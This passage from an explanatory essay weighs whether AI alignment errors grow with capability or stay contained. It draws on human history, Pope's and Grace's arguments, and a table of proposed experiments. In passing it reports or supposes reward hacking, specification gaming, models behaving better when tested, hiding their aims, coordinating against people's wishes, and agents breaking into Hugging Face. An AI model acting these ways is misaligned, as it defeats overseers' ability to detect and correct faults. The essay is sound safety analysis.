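Four differences affect how much the human record can tell us about AI.

AI developers can watch a system learn, stop the training and start again, whereas natural selection couldn't intervene when humans invented condoms. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more learning than the process that created it, and then leave it unsupervised, which he thinks no sane developer would do.

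Defenders of the growing-error argument can best reply that watching helps only if overseers can recognize an error, which is hard when reward hacking looks like success or a model behaves better in tests. Overseers also can't rely on a model to correct itself as humans do, because self-correction serves the aims of whoever does the correcting. Defenders of the contained-error argument can answer that overseers don't need to catch every error at once. For example, repairing flawed coding tasks during training almost eliminated reward hacking in controlled experiments.

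Pope allows that AI abilities could grow quickly if AI systems did most AI research or gathered their own training data. He considers the second route riskier, because a model's goals depend more on its data than on its design. But he expects today's alignment methods to keep working with ordinary engineering effort. To test this, he proposes that researchers pick one alignment method and one advance in capability, then check whether the advance makes the method less effective. His 2023 lists of eight methods and eleven advances give 88 pairs to test.

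Pope's eleven advances didn't include training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which became common later. This training increased specification gaming in all four models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. They measured behavior rather than the strength of a particular alignment method, so their comparison isn't quite Pope's test. The result shows that an advance can make behavior worse, but not that all alignment methods fail at once, which is the prediction Pope was disputing.

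The human record also averages over billions of people. When some Londoners ruined themselves with gin, others could still pass laws against it. If a single AI system could do irreversible harm, the average would matter much less. With 1,000 independent systems, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. If disaster required half of them to err, the chance would be practically zero. But copies of one model share its flaws, so their errors are not independent.

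Grace doubts that one somewhat superhuman system could overpower humanity, because human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that much depends on how advanced systems arise. A system that rapidly rewrites itself is likely to become a single-minded maximizer, whereas an economy of many AI systems that build new versions of one another may reward reliability. But many systems can cooperate against people's wishes, and Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than humans at coordination.

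Finally, societies have usually learned from harm they survived. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and the industry investigated every accident. AI developers have also learned from failures, as when OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, whose main ways of failing are well understood.

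The growing-error argument is most worrying if an early failure could leave people unable to correct the system. We can't judge how likely that is from human history, because people can only look back on a past they survived. Defenders of the argument can add that warnings may come late, since the smaller networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment gave little sign of what the larger ones would do. Supporters of the contained-error argument can reply that a dangerous system will probably have weaker predecessors with milder versions of the same fault, and that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a fault in internal tests.

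Human history makes both arguments plausible but can't establish either. It shows that drives can outlast their benefits and that people often respond to visible harm. But it doesn't tell us what happens when an overseer is watching an AI system, the system's options grow within months, its copies share a flaw, or one failure might be irreversible.

### What to look for in the next models

Experiments on new AI systems could distinguish the arguments better than further examples from human history.

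| What to test | Result that favors growing errors | Result that favors contained errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks increasingly unlike the training, but equally hard for each model | The gap between measured and hidden scores widens faster in more capable models | The gap stays the same or shrinks |
| New loopholes, after training against known ones | Models exploit them as readily as before | Models avoid or report them |
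| Behavior when a model has no reason to suspect a test | Worse than in tests, especially in more capable models | About the same as in tests |
| Pope's pairs of alignment methods and capability advances | Advances make several methods fail together | Ordinary engineering restores the methods |
| Systems that can revise their own instructions | They drop competing goals and pursue one | They keep their limits and accept correction |
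| Serious incidents | They come without milder warnings | Developers see and fix milder versions first |

Grace's account suggests another test. If AI goals are close to human ones, people who hear an AI's plans shouldn't be able to tell them from a person's. Researchers could try this with plans for unfamiliar situations and for using much greater resources, where the growing-error argument predicts the largest differences. A system that hid its aims could pass, so researchers would also need to check what it did.

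A few generations of well-behaved models would be weak evidence that errors stay contained, because the growing-error argument also predicts little harm until systems act far outside their training. In the earlier example, the true value is still 90 when x reaches 100, ten times the training limit. Judged only by its results, the system would be doing more good than ever. But the difference between its goal and the true value would already have grown from 1 to 10 percent, and developers who measured that difference could act long before the benefit peaked at x = 500.
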